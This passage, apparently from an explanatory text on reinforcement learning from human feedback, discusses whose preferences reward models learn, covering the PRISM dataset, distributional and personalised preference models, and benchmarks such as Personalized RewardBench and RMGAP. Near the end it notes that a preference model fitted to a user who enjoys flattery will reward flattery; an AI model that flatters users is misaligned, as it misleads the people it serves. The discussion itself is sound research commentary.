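- Continuity: if A is best and C is worst, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
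- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in its place.

The conditions about gambles matter because a policy samples its responses at random, and RLHF maximises their average score. The theorem justifies maximising an average only if the scores are utilities in its sense. Bradley-Terry scores come from how consistently people choose between two texts, which doesn't show how they would feel about a gamble between texts.

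Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying the online textbook that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the choice is framed, and may become intransitive when the options are complex. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) add in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that RLHF presumes one model can represent many people by combining their utilities. The theorem doesn't support this, because it concerns a single person. Adding up utilities requires a common unit for different people's feelings, and economists disagree about whether one exists.

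Preference models predict most held-out choices, so they can be useful even if their assumptions hold only roughly. But this accuracy doesn't establish that people are better off when the average score is higher.

### Who does the judging

The InstructGPT team was open about whose preferences its models had learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most of the customers whose prompts the team used had joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The team did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

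To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeller judge most comparisons, which hid many of the disagreements between labellers. They suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text would particularly affect that group. Neither a Borda count nor a simple majority vote gives them this extra weight.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who made each judgement. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged many of them to discuss their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

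The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants often disagreed about which model was best. Participants also preferred different answers to some nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

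Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. A model chosen only by men in the US sample was usually worse for that sample as a whole than one chosen by a representative group of the same size. When only white participants chose, average satisfaction seemed to be slightly higher than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off.

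In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was participants' first choice 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance among four answers but short of a majority. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the dataset probably understates how much people's preferences differ worldwide.

### Predicting a range of scores

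One way to show disagreement is to train a preference model to output a distribution of scores for each answer, which Siththaranjan and colleagues do using ordinary comparisons. A wide distribution suggests that the answer's value depends on information missing from the model's input, such as who is judging or what instructions they received.

Researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some comparisons were judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The preference models were given no information about which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a language model's safety training.

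| Preference model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the team ranked answers by its low end, the score that an answer had a 1% chance of falling below. A helpful but harmful answer scores well by one standard and badly by the other, so its low end is very low. This caution suits dangerous requests, but on a question of taste or politics it could let a few people's strong dislike rule out an answer that everyone else values.

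### Scoring for one person

A distribution of scores doesn't show which score applies to a particular user. Personalised preference models try to predict that user's score from information about the person or group. PAL, for example, represents each person's taste as a mixture of a few typical tastes, and VPL infers hidden variables that describe the person's preferences.

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, tests such models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions and a rubric listing what that user wants from the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human raters found both answers accurate, but gave the first an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second no more than 1.5.

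The table gives the share of pairs in which a model preferred the answer that followed the rubric. A profile contains the user's earlier questions or a summary of them.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with profile and rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| PAL (8B), no profile | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| PAL (8B), with profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
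| VPL (8B), no profile | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| VPL (8B), with profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary preference model (3B), no profile | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

Gemini had no information about the user when it scored 75.9%, the best result without a rubric, so that score doesn't measure how well it personalises. It could still beat chance because users often want what most people want, such as a clear answer. Raters also found the answers that avoided the rubric somewhat less helpful in general, so helpfulness was another way to tell the answers apart.

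Gemini's near-perfect results with the rubric show that judging an answer is easy when the user's preferences are spelled out, but inferring them from the user's history is much harder. Adding the raw history to the input of ordinary preference models made them less accurate. Using a separate model to turn the history into a predicted rubric made up for the loss and sometimes improved accuracy. Across five methods and three subjects, 8-billion-parameter preference models trained with profiles did better than those trained without them in 12 of 15 comparisons, but none of them matched the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model without a profile. The test may be unfair to PAL and VPL, since the team had to adapt them to users with only one test question each.

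The benchmark paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that the benchmark is a good guide to which preference models will train the best personalised policies. Among six preference models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The model with the lowest accuracy came second by both measures of answer quality.

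### Following a stated preference

Users can also say what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether preference models respond to such requests. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. The models then wrote a request to suit each answer and two paraphrases of that request. For a task about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation that would suit a safety workshop for teenagers.

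A preference model succeeds if it gives its highest score to the answer that suits the request, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank all four answers, did best of the 24 models at 49.27%. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork preference model reached 49.16% and was far more stable, ranking the answers identically for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

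A preference model that misses these differences would push a policy towards a single style, whatever users asked for. However, Zhou and Li tested only open models, and language models wrote both the requests and the answers. The researchers checked a fifth of the data by hand but did not measure how often people would choose the intended answer, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

### Personal tastes and common standards

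Personalisation lets people with different tastes get different answers rather than the majority's choice. But what people prefer isn't always good for them. Kirk and colleagues note that people may be short-sighted or lack information, citing participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. A preference model fitted to someone who enjoys flattery will reward flattery. When developers pool comparisons, other people's choices can outweigh one person's mistake, but a score fitted to one person lacks that protection. Some preferences also affect others, such as wanting a chatbot to take one side in a political dispute.

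A common standard is easier to check because developers can publish it, as Anthropic has done with its constitution, and outsiders can test whether a model follows it. But someone has to choose the standard. Developers who only pool comparisons still make that choice when they hire labellers, write instructions and select the answers to compare.

PRISM's participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed widely about how important it was for a model to match their own values, with an average rating of 54. These ratings support a common standard for facts and more personal choice over style, but they don't settle how a model should answer a question about abortion. For such questions, Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers be open about how individuals disagree before deciding how to combine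 their preferences.
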